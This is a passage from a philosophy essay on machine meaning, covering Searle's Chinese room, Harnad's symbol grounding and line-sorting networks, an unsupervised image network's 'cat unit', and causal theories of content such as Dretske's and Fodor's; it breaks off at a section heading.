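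This is convincing if a symbol can only have meaning for somebody who is aware of what it is connected to. But defenders of causal theories of content deny that. A small child can think about dogs without knowing how dogs affect her eyes and brain, and on a causal theory it is enough that dogs affect them in the right way. Searle can reply that the child is conscious of dogs and the man isn't conscious of egg foo yung, but that reply relies on the link between meaning and consciousness that the room was supposed to support.

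### Whether learning helps

Kugel (2004), in *The Chinese room is a trick*, agrees with Searle that there is no understanding in the room, but argues that this is because the room simulates a computer badly, and that fixing the simulation would produce understanding. One defect that might need fixing is that the rule book never learns from experience, whereas computers can change what they have stored and use the changes later. The man with the slips does learn in this way, but no understanding of grippers obviously results. Kugel could fairly object that sorting eight slips is nothing like holding a conversation, and that much better learning might produce understanding.

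Searle meant his argument to cover any program, however, and a program that learns is still a program. The rules for starting and dividing piles stay the same. Only the piles change, and the man can change them without knowing what they are for. He could in principle carry out even much better learning by hand, so improving the learning will not by itself answer Searle. To answer him, the learning would have to give some reason to think that something other than the man understands.

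Tim Crane suggested another way learning could help. In *The Mechanical Mind* (1991) he wrote that if Searle also started acting in the world of Chinese people, he would plausibly "before too long come to realize what these symbols mean". This is surely true, just as the man with the slips would soon guess what the numbers were if he could watch the robot at work as the slips arrived. But he would be using ideas of light and of gripping that he already had, and it doesn't follow that a program without those ideas could acquire them the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crane himself concludes that the symbols might begin to have meaning if the world had some effect on the room, and that to accept this is to concede that thinking is not simply the manipulation of symbols. He objects that Searle begs the question against AI, but thinks Searle's assumption is correct.

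In *A chinese room that understands* (2002), Herbert Simon and Eisenstadt claim that people have already programmed a computer to understand ordinary language. Simon's earlier bold claims about computers had been Searle's target. Rapaport reports that the paper offers precise tests, such as translating and answering questions, and presents three programs. He finds the claim underwhelming because each program covers only part of a theory of language understanding, but he counts the work as progress. Tests like these measure competent performance, and Searle had already assumed that his room performs perfectly.

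A more interesting test would be whether a program could learn to apply words to what it senses. Suppose somebody outside adds one Chinese character to the slip when the gripper closes on an object and a different character when it doesn't. The man soon notices which character goes with which pile. When a new slip arrives with only a brightness on it, he can add the right character. To a Chinese speaker outside, he seems to be describing what the robot will find, but he has no idea what either character means.

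Still, his position differs somewhat from that of the man in the original room, because his characters lead to numbers that vary with the light on a camera rather than only to other characters. Anyone who thinks that understanding a simple word is the ability to apply it correctly to new cases will say that the system as a whole has started to understand two words. Searle would say the only change is that a symbol the man doesn't understand now follows a number instead of another such symbol.

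Rapaport goes further than most of Searle's critics and holds that relations inside the program are enough for meaning. He thinks Searle talks as if meaning were something out in the world that has to be attached to a program's symbols. Rapaport points out that things in the world can affect a program only after a device has converted them into input signals. The program can then connect its words with those signals, and he suggests this connection could be the meaning. On this view, the man's link between a character and a pile is a very small piece of semantics, though it is also just more syntax.

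The gardener's room is a problem for this suggestion, because the relations between characters and piles could be the same there while the characters meant "sprouted" and "did not sprout". Rapaport could say that the two systems share an internal kind of meaning and differ only in their surroundings. But that internal meaning does not determine whether a character is about grippers or seeds, which is what people want to know for most purposes.

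The philosopher Vincent Müller thinks the difficulty arises before any learning begins. In his view, connecting a symbol with a thing requires an intention to use the symbol for that thing. If a purely computational system starts with symbols that already mean something, learning did not give them their meaning. If its symbols don't yet mean anything, the system has no intentions, since an intention is itself about something, and so it cannot make the first connection. The man in the room intends to follow the rules, and the people outside intend to help their robot, but nobody in the room intends a pile to stand for dark patches.

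Müller's premise is plausible for a scientist who introduces a new term, but much less so for a baby, who presumably doesn't form an intention before some state of her brain can be about faces. Teleological theories don't require an intention either, since they hold that learning or selection can determine what a state is about. So the argument is weak against someone who thinks that no choice is required, though it is effective against someone who imagines a program choosing what its symbols will mean.

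This answer leaves a related worry, which is that nothing depends on whether the man's predictions succeed. A programmer decided that one failure in four was acceptable, and the man is no worse off if a pile always gives wrong predictions, whereas a hungry animal that reaches for the wrong patch goes without food. Tom Ziemke argued in 2016 that a robot body with several layers of bodily regulation might provide a basis for emotion and meaning. Such a machine would at least have some needs of its own for its classes to serve.

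### Networks and the Chinese gym

Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they thought it used the wrong kind of processing. They saw the brain as a connectionist system, a network of simple units that turns one pattern of activity into another without applying rules to symbols. In *Microcognition* (1991), Andy Clark similarly accepted that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but denied that this was true of every computational model. He wrote that brains matter for their "variable and flexible substructures", which programs like Schank's do not have.

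Searle had answered a version of this in 1980, when people suggested simulating every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines the man operating a huge set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and eventually a Chinese answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to produce mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the man's ignorance of Chinese is no longer much of an argument here, since he is just opening valves. The case depends on the feeling that waterworks don't understand things. Ray Kurzweil replied that the same argument would show that brains don't understand, because they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

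In Scientific American in January 1990, Searle replaced the room with a Chinese gym, a hall full of people who each do the job of one unit in a network. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle thinks the hall doesn't either.

The sorting can also move to the gym. Three people each remember one number, say 14, 22 and 50. Somebody calls out the brightness on a new slip, for example 16. The person with the closest number announces the prediction that has usually been right for her, then moves her number halfway towards the new one, from 14 to 15. Over many slips, each number should settle near the middle of a different group of brightnesses. There are no piles any more. Each person knows only her own number and prediction, and none of them needs to realise that together they are sorting the slips into classes.

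The room and the hall both plainly sort the slips, although the man in the room could see his three piles and the people in the hall knew of no classes. What the people in a system know is therefore a poor guide to what classes the system has. This supports Jack Copeland's reply to the gym argument. He grants that the individual players don't understand Chinese, but denies that anything follows about the whole simulation. He calls the mistake of reasoning from part to whole "even more glaring here" than in the original argument. He also denies that connectionism implies that a room full of people could simulate a brain.

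Copeland is right about the logic, but a gym full of people calling out numbers is no evidence that the gym understands anything, and the Churchlands still need to explain why a network should succeed where rules fail. It is also unclear how deeply networks and rules differ, since engineers usually run networks as programs on ordinary computers. One person with enough time and paper could do the arithmetic for everyone in the gym, which would be the same situation as Searle's original room with a longer rule book.

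### Who chose the classes

Learning does affect the complaint that people have chosen everything in advance. A programmer chose the limit of 10 and the maximum error rate of a quarter, and decided to group the slips by the first number and test them by the second. We can check how much of the result comes from those choices by changing one of them. If the limit is 40 instead of 10, all eight slips go into one pile. Five of them have a 1, so the prediction for the pile is 1, which is wrong for the other three. That is more than a quarter, so the man divides the pile, again at 18. He ends up with two piles instead of three, and again all the predictions are correct.

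The gap between the piles around 20 and 50 existed only because the programmer had picked a limit of 10. The boundary between 16 and 20 appears whether the limit is 10 or 40, because the gripper's results changed there, and the programmer need not have known about it. Schank's restaurant scripts and the medical expert systems contained no boundaries of this kind. Here people supply the description "too dark to be worth reaching for", but they did not decide which patches it fits.

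It is less clear that the man's corrections are about objects. Suppose the gripper closes on a cup but its switch jams, so the next slip reads (22, 0). The slip joins the pile that holds 20 and 21 and predicts 1. If no other slips join the pile before the next check, its prediction has failed on one slip out of three, and the man must divide the pile at 21.5. His rules are the same whether the pile is about objects the robot could grip, the switch, or just the numbers on the slips. On the first reading, the prediction was true and he has damaged a good class. On the other two, it was false and he was right to divide the pile.

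A teleological theory might provide an answer. The piles help the robot grip things, and if that is their function, then they are about objects and the jammed switch misled the man. Searle would reply that this function comes from the people outside, who wanted things gripped and who read the man's results. That reply is easy to make while the piles are useless until somebody reads them. If the piles controlled the gripper directly, the robot could use its classes without anyone reading them, and Searle would have to rely on his other claim, that using symbols successfully is not enough for them to mean anything to the user.

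## Harnad's category-learning network and the symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked what could make symbols mean something to their user if using them successfully is not enough. He compared a computer program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each character she looks up is defined by other characters, which she then has to look up too, until she comes back to ones she has already seen. By then she knows which characters go with which, but not, for example, that one of them means horse.

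The dictionary would help someone who already knew Chinese, or who had another language to translate it into. Harnad imagines a learner with no first language, and a program has none either. Solving the symbol grounding problem would require a system's symbols to get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, says that a very large dictionary would not solve the symbol grounding problem, even though it might have only one interpretation that made all its definitions come out right. Even if someone could prove that the interpretation was unique, it would still come from the mind of an interpreter outside the system.

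Harnad accepts Searle's conclusion that running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese. But Searle asked whether a whole system understands, while Harnad asks how a symbol such as "horse" could be connected with horses without anybody's help. A robot might have that connection and still not understand anything. Harnad says that grounding is not the same as meaning, and that nobody can prove it is either necessary or sufficient for meaning. He conjectures that a robot able to do everything people can do would have a mind, though he also came to hold that meaning requires feeling.

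### From the senses to names

Harnad's proposal begins with the pattern a thing leaves on the senses, such as the light from a horse falling on a retina or a camera. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of this pattern that preserves its shape. A system can tell two things apart by laying one icon over the other and checking how well they match. Icons are less useful for identifying a thing, because the same horse leaves a different pattern from every angle.

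The system needs a categorical representation to say what a thing is. This is an icon reduced to the features that reliably separate members of a class from everything else. In Harnad's proposal, a learning mechanism finds those features. He considers neural networks good candidates but says any mechanism that could find the features would fit.

The system then attaches an arbitrary name to each class and combines the names into descriptions. Suppose it can already pick out horses and stripes by sight. If someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise the first zebra it sees. The name "zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". In an ordinary program only syntax limits how symbols combine, but in this system "horse" also has to fit the sensor input.

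Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, doubt that the required features exist. They cite research suggesting that people's classes have blurred and shifting edges, even for birds, and a study in which infants grouped objects by use rather than appearance. Harnad replies that people can't discover by introspection which features they use, and that these features may be complicated, such as having one property or lacking another. This is a fair answer for birds, since people sort most birds by sight and so must be using some visible features. It is much less convincing for a class like good actions, whose members may have nothing in common that a sensor could detect.

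The zebra step also has to explain words for things that don't exist. Harnad's example is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes without trace whenever anyone tries to observe it. Nobody could learn this name from examples, but he thinks it is as well grounded as "zebra" if "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in its description are grounded. Christiansen and Chater object that a word without a definition would then have to get its meaning from real instances, so one could find out what exists by checking which words lack definitions. They think the only way to avoid this absurd result is to say that every word has a definition, which they believe nobody has ever claimed. Harnad does need a great many words to have definitions, and psychologists mostly doubt that ordinary words have them.

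### Networks that sort lines

People see two shades of yellow as more alike than a yellow and a green, even when the wavelengths within each pair differ by the same amount. Psychologists call this categorical perception. For colours it is probably mostly inborn, but it can also result from learning. In experiments that Harnad helped to run, people learned to sort artificial textures, or to tell male chicks from female. Those who succeeded then judged members of the same class to be more alike, or members of different classes less alike, than did people who had not learned to sort them.

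Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, looked for the same effect in small simulated networks. Each network had eight input units, a middle layer of "hidden" units, usually four, and eight or nine output units. Its task was to sort eight lines into short ones and long ones. There were no actual lines, only rows of eight numbers, which the researchers wrote in six different ways. A line of length 4, for example, might look like this:

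| Code | Line 4 |
|---|---|
| Place | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Thermometer | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Coarse place | 0 .001 .1 .99 .1 .001 0 0 |
| Coarse thermometer | .90 .99 .99 .90 .1 .001 0 0 |
| Place with lateral inhibition | .1 .1 .001 .99 .001 .1 .1 .1 |
| Thermometer with lateral inhibition | .8 .9 .9 .99 .001 .1 .1 .1 |

The researchers counted the thermometer codes as more iconic because the code for a long line includes everything in the code for a shorter one, as it might on a retina. In the plain place code, line 4 has no more in common with line 5 than with line 8. The coarse codes let some activity spread to neighbouring units, and lateral inhibition damps the nearest neighbours to sharpen edges.

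Training had two stages, and both used backpropagation, a method that compares a network's output with the correct output and adjusts the connections to reduce the difference. First the network learned to reproduce each input as its output. The researchers then measured how far apart any two lines were inside it, using the activity of the hidden units. If line X produces the activities x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ and line Y produces y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄, the distance between them is

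√[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (x₃ − y₃)² + (x₄ − y₄)²].

Two lines that produced almost the same activities would be hard for the network to tell apart. After this stage, the distances between the activities for different lines were all equal in the plain place code, but in the thermometer codes they grew with the difference in length.

In the second stage, the network had to keep reproducing its input and also name each line, with one name for lines 1 to 4 and another for lines 5 to 8. For each code, the researchers trained 50 networks on the first stage and used each of those to train 10 on the second, for a total of 500 sorting networks per code. They then measured the distances again. On average, lines with the same name had moved closer together or lines with different names had moved further apart. The effect was clear with all six codes.

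The researchers tried several ways to make the effect disappear. They suspected that it came from squeezing eight inputs through a few hidden units, but it was still there with 12. With only 2, most networks never learned to sort the lines. The effect also didn't depend on overtraining, because a weaker version had already appeared by the time the two classes first separated. It was much weaker, and did not appear with every code, when they compared networks that had only learned to copy with separate networks that had learned both tasks.

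Their explanation depends on how these networks learn. In a network with three hidden units, each line corresponds to a point inside a cube, because each unit's activity ranges from 0 to 1. Learning to copy the lines pushes the points as far apart as the cube and the code allow. To name the lines, the network then has to separate the short ones from the long ones with a plane, so some points have to move. The learning rule pushes hardest on points near the plane. With the less iconic codes, the points sometimes started in arrangements that the network never separated.

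Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, repeated the work with 12 lines in three classes to check whether the effect depended on having only two classes, and the results were much the same. They also trained some networks to name only lines 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 12, and then tested them on the six lines in between. A network with the coarse thermometer code sorted these correctly, but one with the plain place code did not, as one would expect, because in that code line 2 is no more like line 1 than like line 12.

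These results give a plausible account of why sorting things into classes should change how similar they look, but they show much less about grounding. The row 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 could just as well stand for a temperature or for four apples, and the network would process it in the same way. Christiansen and Chater object to connectionist models in general on these grounds, arguing that a network's internal states reflect the structure of the input but not what the input is supposed to represent. Harnad agrees, and calls the networks he tested "isolated toy nets". The 1991 experiments test one component of his full proposal but leave out the part meant to provide the grounding, which is input from real objects acting on real sensors.

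### Sensing and the man in the room

Harnad thinks real sensors would also protect a machine from Searle's argument. In *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets* (1993), he argues that Searle's argument works because a program doesn't depend on what runs it, so Searle can run it as well as any computer. But a camera or an eye is a transducer, a device that turns one kind of physical signal into another. No program can replace it, because a simulated camera doesn't respond to the light in the room.

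This matters for Harnad's Total Turing Test, a harder version of Alan Turing's test. In Turing's version, a machine passes if a person exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human being. In Harnad's, a robot must also be indistinguishable from a person in how it recognises, handles and describes things in the world. Suppose a robot that can pass Harnad's test is looking at a statue of the Buddha, and Searle carries out its program himself. If he gets only the output of the robot's camera, he is not doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see the statue shows nothing about the robot. If he also does the camera's work by looking at the statue, he sees it. Harnad concludes that Searle can't do everything the robot does and still truthfully say that he sees nothing.

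In his reply, *The Failures of Computationalism* (also 1993), Searle again imagines himself inside the robot's head. This time the robot announces in Chinese that it has just seen a big fat Buddha. Searle says that neither he nor the robot saw anything, and that symbols produced by transducers, like those on the ticker tape, are still only symbols.

Searle answers the objection that he is only part of the system by imagining that damage to his visual cortex has left him blind, although the light-sensitive cells in his eyes still work. The robot uses those cells as its sensors. Every part of the system now belongs to him, and he still sees nothing. If Harnad says that even this is not the whole system, Searle thinks the claim becomes trivial, because anything identical to a normal Searle would obviously see.

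This is a good answer to Harnad's claim that if Searle did the transducers' work himself, he would have to see. But it does not show that nothing sees the statue. To conclude that, one would have to assume that Searle would know if any system inside him could see, and the case of the man who memorises the rule book needs the same kind of assumption. Searle says that neither the room nor the robot has any way of getting from syntax to semantics that he lacks, but his opponents deny this about the whole system.

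In *Intentionality and Computationalism* (1990), Dyer rejects Harnad's premise. He thinks the ordinary Turing Test is still an adequate test of intentionality and that computation could be enough for intentionality without any transducers. One reason to sympathize with Dyer is that people who go blind still mean something by "horse". Harnad can reply that they keep much of their other sensory and motor equipment. On his account, this equipment makes up a large part of the brain, so removing all of it would leave very little.

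Even if Harnad is right about transducers, it is unclear how much of the robot they exempt from Searle's Chinese room argument. The camera turns light into signals, but a program could do everything after that, including finding the features, drawing the boundary and attaching the name. Harnad says he would not mind if a program did the network's part, but a man could then do that part by hand. In the line-sorting simulations, the man could do everything, since they had no sensors.

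Harnad's own argument about networks supports this conclusion. He imagines three rooms that give equally good answers in Chinese. The first contains a real network whose units all work at the same time, the second contains a computer that simulates the network step by step, and the third contains Searle, who carries out the simulation by hand. Harnad argues that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, the computer doesn't either, and the real network doesn't unless somebody can explain why working in parallel should matter. His exemption from Searle's argument therefore covers the sensors but not the process that forms the classes.

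Harnad could reply that this objection divides the robot in the wrong place. The whole chain from the light to the name connects "horse" with horses, and the man in the middle is only one link in it. That seems right, but it is a version of the systems reply, and it would protect very simple machines from the objection too. If somebody connected a thermometer to Schank's restaurant program, the man running the program would no longer be the whole system, but nobody would think that the program now understood hamburgers. Harnad would point out that the thermometer does nothing to help answer questions about restaurants, whereas his robot could not pass its test without sensors. But this shows only that the robot needs sensors to perform well, which does not settle whether its classes mean anything to it.

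Harnad comes close to admitting this in *Harnad responds*. He says that no test can guarantee that a machine has a mind. A grounded robot acts on the things people take its symbols to be about, so it has more than syntax. But he asks whether that makes its meanings intrinsic, or whether they still depend on an interpreter despite the robot's connection to those things. He thinks neither logic nor experiment can decide.

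### Who chose the boundary

Each of the eight lines is one unit longer than the last, so nothing about them favours a division between 4 and 5. The researchers chose that boundary and trained the networks to reproduce it, and they could just as well have chosen one between 2 and 3. In the example with the numbered slips, by contrast, the boundary at 18 came from the gripper's results. The line-sorting networks did develop their own arrangement of hidden activity to separate the two classes, but people had decided which classes those were.

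Harnad and colleagues defend the use of a teacher. They point out that the divisions an animal needs may not be obvious from what it senses, and that the consequences of its mistakes may be the best guide. Harnad later illustrated this with a world of only mushrooms, some edible and some slightly poisonous, which look almost the same. A forager eats a few, gets sick, and begins to call some of them "toadstools". She makes a mistake if she eats one that makes her ill, or if she refuses one and goes hungry while a friend enjoys it. These consequences train the networks in her head until she can tell the two kinds apart.

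Nobody has to label the mushrooms for her, so the objection does not defeat Harnad's general proposal, but it does apply to the networks he tested. The researchers wrote the list of correct answers that served as feedback, and the only consequence of a wrong answer was that the program adjusted some connections. Harnad and colleagues also mention that networks trained without a teacher can show categorical perception. If so, compression and separation do not require labels, and somebody could look for the effect in a network whose classes nobody had chosen.

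### What the name means

Even without the teacher, it would still be unclear what a name means. In the plain thermometer code, a network could sort all eight lines perfectly by checking whether the fifth unit is on. If a network that had learned to do this were given the row 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0, a line of length 2 that starts further along, it would label it "long". This would be a mistake if the name means "long", but not if it means "reaches the fifth position", and the eight training examples fit both meanings equally well.

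Christiansen and Chater argue that every attempt to ground symbols by correlating them with features faces this difficulty, which is a form of the disjunction problem. In their example, someone mistakes a pattern of shadows at night for a person, so the concept they applied might mean "person or pattern of shadows".

Fred Dretske, a philosopher who tried to explain content in terms of information, suggested in 1981 that a concept gets its content during learning, so any mistakes come later. Christiansen and Chater reply that even a perfect teacher can show the learner only a finite number of people, and the concept "person or pattern of shadows" may fit all of them. What the learner has learned depends on how she would respond to new cases, including patterns of shadows.

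They also consider the suggestion that only responses in good conditions should count, but one has to know what the concept means before one can say which conditions are good for applying it. Night is a bad time for recognising people, so perhaps the learner's responses at night could be ignored. But night is an excellent time for detecting people-or-shadows, and if that is the concept, she goes wrong by day, when she fails to respond to the shadows.

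Harnad answers that error poses no problem that matters to psychology. The forager is wrong when she eats the wrong thing or refuses the right one. The features she relies on are provisional, and she may have to replace them when she moves to a new place. People also learn to handle new cases from limited examples, so a good enough learning mechanism must be able to do the same. He adds that small models leave far more possibilities open than a robot with the full range of human abilities would.

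This explains error better than correlation alone does. Suppose that every poisonous mushroom in the forager's valley has white gills, and her networks have learned to respond to white gills. In the next valley she refuses a harmless white-gilled mushroom and goes hungry. Harnad can call that a mistake even though the feature was present, because her need for food provides a standard that doesn't depend on the feature. The line-sorting networks had no such needs, so after training only the researchers' intentions could make their answers wrong.

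But her needs do not fully determine what her word means. Suppose a perfectly good mushroom contains a parasite that makes her ill, and she calls it a toadstool. Her illness seems to confirm the label, but she was wrong if "toadstool" means "poisonous mushroom" and right if it means "mushroom that will make me ill". Harnad says that what mushrooms and toadstools really are is not at issue. He may be right if the aim is to explain how people sort them, but that does not answer Christiansen and Chater's question about what her word means.

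## An image network that formed classes without labels

Harnad and colleagues chose the classes for their networks to learn, but in 2012 researchers from Google and Stanford presented a much larger network that had learned without any labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without being told which pictures contained one. They were interested partly because success would mean that a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without guidance or rewards, whereas Harnad's forager had to get ill before she could tell mushrooms from toadstools.

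### The experiment

The researchers took one random frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and shrank it to 200 by 200 pixels. Their network had nine layers, which repeated the same three steps three times. In the first step, units responded to patterns in a small region of the image. In the second, units pooled the responses of their neighbours so that a pattern could shift a little without changing the result. The third evened out the contrast. The network had about a billion adjustable connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

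In each of the three stages, the training program tried to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ [ ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) ]

Here xᵢ is the input from the i-th image, W₁ᵀ turns it into a code, and W₂ turns the code back into a copy of the input. The first term is the error in the copy. The second penalizes the activity of the pooling units, where Hⱼ specifies which parts of the code the j-th unit pools, ε is a small constant, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty favors using few pooling units per image and pooling similar features together. The formula has no term for cats, faces or any other class.

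The researchers looked for a face detector only after training. They tested each unit on 37,000 labelled images, 13,026 of which showed faces. For each unit they tried 20 cut-off values, counted any activity above the cut-off as "face", and kept the best score. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no". They searched for a cat unit in the same way, using 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. The best one scored 74.8% (74.6% in one of their tables), again compared with 64.8% for always answering "no".

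The cat unit was wrong about one picture in four. Some unit would probably have beaten 64.8% by luck, because there were so many units and cut-offs to choose from. But luck explains very little of the result. When the researchers tested the network before training, with random connections, its best units scored only 66.0% on cats and 67.0% on faces.

They also repeated the training after removing every image in which a standard face-detection program found a face. The best face unit then scored 72.5%, slightly worse than a simple filter cut from one of the training images. The original unit evidently owed much of its accuracy to the faces in the videos.

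People still influenced the classes indirectly by deciding what to film and upload. Le and colleagues note that cats are quite common on YouTube.

### Label-free models since then

Training without labels now works much better. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe a 7-billion-parameter image network from Meta that is self-supervised, meaning its training task comes from the images themselves. They kept the trained network fixed and added components that used its output. The combined systems scored 66.1 out of 100 on a standard test of finding objects and 63.0 on a test of dividing a scene into labelled regions, outperforming systems built specially for those jobs. On ordinary image classification, networks trained without labels have caught up with networks trained on them.

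Some of these networks also seem to separate objects from their backgrounds without being taught to. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes DINO, an earlier network in the same family. Maps of the parts of an image that DINO weighted most heavily closely resembled outlines of the objects, although it was trained without any such outlines.

DINOv3 also involved human choices. Siméoni and colleagues mixed their large general collection with some images from ImageNet, which people had assembled class by class. The class names were not used in training, but people had already chosen which kinds of thing to collect.

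### What makes the unit fire

Even a unit much better than the real one might fire mostly at things other than cats. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of the frames that show a cat and 5% of the others. If 200 out of 10,000 video frames show cats, it fires on 180 of those and 490 others, so only 27% of its 670 firings come from cats.

The same unit would look far better on the pictures that Le and colleagues used for their cat test, because more than a third of them showed cats:

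| Images | With a cat | Without a cat | Firings on cats | Other firings | Share from cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames | 200 | 9,800 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Cat test | 10,000 | 18,409 | 9,000 | 920 | 91% |

Suppose the other firings come from small dogs, foxes and fluffy slippers. Calling the unit a cat detector implies that it makes a mistake when it fires at a slipper. But it could instead be a detector of cats, small dogs, foxes and fluffy slippers, in which case it makes no mistake.

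### Causal theories and the disjunction problem

Philosophers who hold causal theories of content try to settle this by looking at what causes a state. In 1977, Dennis Stampe gave one reason to expect this to work. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Causation also doesn't depend on anybody's interpretation, so it might explain how a state could have original intentionality.

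But slippers also make the unit fire, and if the unit represents whatever makes it fire, all 670 firings are correct. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, explains why causal theories are prone to this disjunction problem. Suppose a state's truth condition is that there is a cat, because a cat caused the state. Then there must have been a cat, so the state is true. A theory like this can explain what a state means only when the state is correct.

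Defining the unit's meaning as the most common cause of its firing doesn't help. If 200 of the 490 other firings came from small dogs, the unit would mean "small dog" on YouTube and "cat" in the test, even though it hadn't changed.

It seems better to treat the most reliable cause as the unit's content. A frame with a cat is 18 times as likely to make the unit fire as a frame without one, however many cats there are. But some patterns of pixels will be more reliable than cats, since the unit misses one cat in ten. Le and colleagues calculated which input would make their face unit respond most strongly, and took the resulting artificial image as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept of faces. If the most reliable cause determines content, the corresponding image for the cat unit is a better candidate for its content than any cat.

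### Dretske's training period

Dretske's answer, that a concept gets its content during learning, relies on a strict definition of information, which he summarises in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983). A signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the reading guarantees it.

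In Dretske's view, a signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the signal, is 1. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know, without looking, that it is red. If a lower probability were enough, information could also be lost as one signal passed it to another. With a threshold of 90%, for example, two steps that are each 91% reliable would both meet it, but the whole chain might not.

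When the example unit fires, there is only a 27% chance that a cat is present, so its firing doesn't carry the information that there is one. Even the 91% in the test would not be enough.

Beliefs can be false, so Dretske can't require every belief to carry information. In 1981 he proposed that a structure in the brain gets its content from the information it developed to carry. While someone is learning about dogs, special care ensures that the signals are good enough to show that a dog is there. Once the structure has developed, a worse signal, such as one from a fox in poor light, can set it off. The learner then falsely believes that a dog is there.

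According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning from having learned. The objection is fair for children, but the image network had such a line because the engineers stopped adjusting its connections after three days.

However, a clear end to training doesn't make the unit about cats. Nobody kept slippers and foxes out of the training videos, and the unit was presumably already firing at them when training stopped. If so, its firing never guaranteed that the frame contained a cat, only that it contained one of the many pixel patterns that can make the unit fire. If the firing represents only the presence of such a pattern, it can never be a mistake.

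Fodor's other objection is even stronger for the image network. He imagined a pupil who has learned to recognise dogs and then mistakes a fox for one. If she had seen the fox during training, it would have had the same effect on her, so she may have learned "dog or fox". A causal theory can't rule this out by appealing to her teacher's intention to teach "dog", because that intention is already about dogs, and the theory is supposed to explain how anything can be about dogs. The image network's training images probably included foxes, and it had no teacher whose intentions might exclude them.

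One could drop the requirement of certainty and ask what the unit was trained to do. The program adjusted the unit to help copy images while using few pooling units. If a slipper looks enough like a cat's face, the unit's firing at it may help produce a good copy, and would then count as a success by the only standard the training used.

### Content from history without a teacher

The philosopher Jesse Prinz combined Dretske's approach with Fodor's in a way that needs no teacher. As Artiga (2012) explains, Prinz holds that a concept means X if it varies lawfully with X and X was its "incipient cause", what first gave rise to it.

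The face unit did much worse in the experiment without faces, which looks like evidence for this sort of history. But the researchers removed whatever the detection program picked out, which probably included some face-like patterns that were not faces, so the result doesn't show whether faces or face-like patterns produced the unit. Le and colleagues report no such experiment for the cat unit. It is also hard to find a first cause for a unit that began with random connections and changed gradually over millions of images.

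Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, agrees that a state's content depends partly on how the state developed, and extends his theory to some networks trained without a teacher. But he thinks content belongs to clusters of similar activity patterns across a whole layer rather than to single units. This may be an improvement, because if other units in the layer respond to slippers but not to cats, the overall pattern could distinguish the two even though the cat unit fires at both. But some slippers would presumably still produce a pattern in the cat cluster, and one would still have to explain why those were mistakes.

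### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution doesn't rely on a training period. On his theory, a state means "cat" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cats cause the state.
2. Other things cause it only because cats do, and cats would still cause it if the other things did not.
3. This dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the state came about.

A person who mistakes foxes for cats seems to satisfy these conditions. If cats no longer made her think of cats, foxes wouldn't either, but she could learn to recognise foxes and still think of cats when she saw a cat. The theory also doesn't depend on how often each thing causes the state, so it doesn't matter that only 27% of the firings come from cats.

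For the unit to represent cats, Fodor's second condition requires that slippers would not set it off if cats did not. Suppose all cats grew long snouts and floppy ears. They might no longer set off the unit, but slippers still would, because neither the slippers nor the network had changed. So the unit's response to slippers does not depend on its response to cats. Both depend on its response to certain patterns of light and dark, so Fodor's conditions favour saying that the unit represents those patterns rather than cats.

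This is a known problem for the theory even when applied to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simplified case in which dogs cause a thought only through a single image on the retina. The conditions then imply that the thought is about the image. In real life, dogs produce many images and sounds, any of which could cause the thought without the others. There may then be no basic law on which all the others depend, in which case the theory would give the thought no meaning. The unit could face either problem, depending on whether it responds to one pattern or to several unrelated ones.

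The third condition creates a further difficulty. Fodor needed it because of cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because they had earlier salivated at food. Salivating at the bell doesn't mean "food", so he excluded dependence that is merely historical. Le and colleagues found that their face unit would have been much less accurate without faces in its training. That dependence is historical too, so on Fodor's theory it doesn't affect what the unit means now.

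Critics also ask why foxes should affect a person's brain only because dogs do. Saying that the person mistakes foxes for dogs assumes that the brain state already means "dog". Even this answer doesn't apply to the network, because cats and slippers affect the unit through the same arithmetic and nothing in the network mistakes slippers for cats.

### Who made it a cat detector

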